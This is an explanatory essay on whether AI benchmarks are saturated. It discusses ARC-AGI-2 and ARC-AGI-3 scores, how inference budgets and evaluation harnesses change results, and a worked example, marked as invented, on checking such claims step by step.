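Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, came close to testing the old winner under the new limits. They combined the leading neural program from 2025 with a small non-neural program of their own, and the pair scored 31.5% on the 2026 contest leaderboard. So even if the new limits were somewhat more generous, about 60 of the 67 points came from newer programs. This estimate is rough because the leaderboard and the final results use different hidden puzzles.

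The contest doesn't limit training compute, however. Frieder's entry used an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that another organisation had paid to train. Frieder compressed the model to fit the contest hardware. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Much of the rise above that score may depend on large models that contestants could not have afforded to train.

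The contest gives only indirect evidence about commercial models. By the end of 2026, a specialised program on modest hardware had far surpassed the score Claude Opus 4.5 reached a year earlier at $2.20 a puzzle. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore no longer requires a large inference budget. But the contest programs are built for these puzzles, so their results don't show what o3 or GPT-6.2 Astra would score at $0.20 a puzzle.

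Faisal describes ARC-AGI-2 as "effectively saturated", which is reasonable for the top entries at the contest's budget. Four teams scored above 85%, with first and fourth place at most about 6 points apart. On a private set of 120 puzzles, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points by the usual formula, so the order of the four could be partly luck. They still have some room to improve. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two ordinary people independently solved each puzzle, so the ceiling should be close to 100%.

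At much smaller budgets, the benchmark is far from saturated. Case and Danger's program scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, less than 1/5,000 of the 2025 winner's cost.

### Two ways to run the third version

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tests models with two kinds of surrounding software, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores that Faisal reports differ greatly:

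| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With adapters, both models are near the ceiling and only 2.5 points apart. In the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, they are 20 points apart and neither is close to the ceiling. The same benchmark can therefore look saturated or not depending on the setup, even when the models are the same.

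Higher spending doesn't explain the difference. ARC Prize published the total cost of running the earlier GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and lowered the cost by a third. A $20,000 spending limit would have made the standard setup look even worse by comparison.

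In the standard setup, the highest-scoring run also cost the least. ARC Prize explains that the model finished games in fewer moves with more reasoning effort, so it used fewer requests and tokens overall. These are amounts spent, not limits set in advance, so they don't show that a smaller budget improves performance.

This version also has a contest with fixed hardware. Frieder's entry ran on one processor for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, while the winner scored 72.56% on the private games. Better programs therefore have plenty of room to improve on these scores at the same budget.

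### Checking a claim step by step

Suppose someone announces that a benchmark of 500 questions is saturated. An older model scored 62%, but new models A and B now score 94% and 93%. Further tests give these invented results:

| Budget per question | Old model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 62% | 88% | 71% |
| $5 | 84% | 93.8% | 91% |
| $10 | 92% | 94% | 93% |

1. Find the budget behind each score. Here the new models had $10 a question and the old model had $1. An expert would charge $4, so few people would pay for the new scores. So far, the claim is true only of an unusually expensive way to use the models.

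2. Find the older model's score at the new budget. With $10 a question, it gets 92%. Of the 32-point rise from 62% to 94%, the larger budget alone could have supplied 30 points. The new models now look like a very small advance.

3. Check whether the scores have reached a plateau. Between $5 and $10, model A gains 0.2 points, a rate of 0.7 points per tenfold increase in budget, so it has levelled off. Model B gains 2 points and the old model gains 8, so both might score higher with more money. A larger budget would probably bring the three models even closer together.

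4. Look for contamination and wrong answers in the key. A model is contaminated if it has already seen the test questions in training. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that many models do significantly worse on ARC puzzles that are not public. In the invented case, A scores 93% on 500 newly written questions, so memorised answers can explain little of its result. Reviewers find that 25 of the original 500 official answers are wrong, which puts the ceiling at about 95%. Model A is therefore one point below the ceiling, not six. The one-point gap between A and B is also smaller than its standard error of 1.6 points. At $10 a question, the benchmark really is saturated.

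5. Repeat the comparison at a second budget. At $1 a question, A scores 88% and B scores 71%. The gap of 17 points is nearly seven standard errors, so the benchmark still separates the new models easily. A also beats the old model by 26 points, compared with 2 points at the higher budget.

The second budget should be one that could overturn the claim. If models appear tied or close to the ceiling, it should be smaller, preferably an amount users would pay. If they appear to have stopped improving well below the ceiling, it should be larger, because a budget cap may be limiting their scores. In the invented case, someone with $10 to spend per question needs a harder benchmark, while someone with $1 can still use this one and should choose model A.
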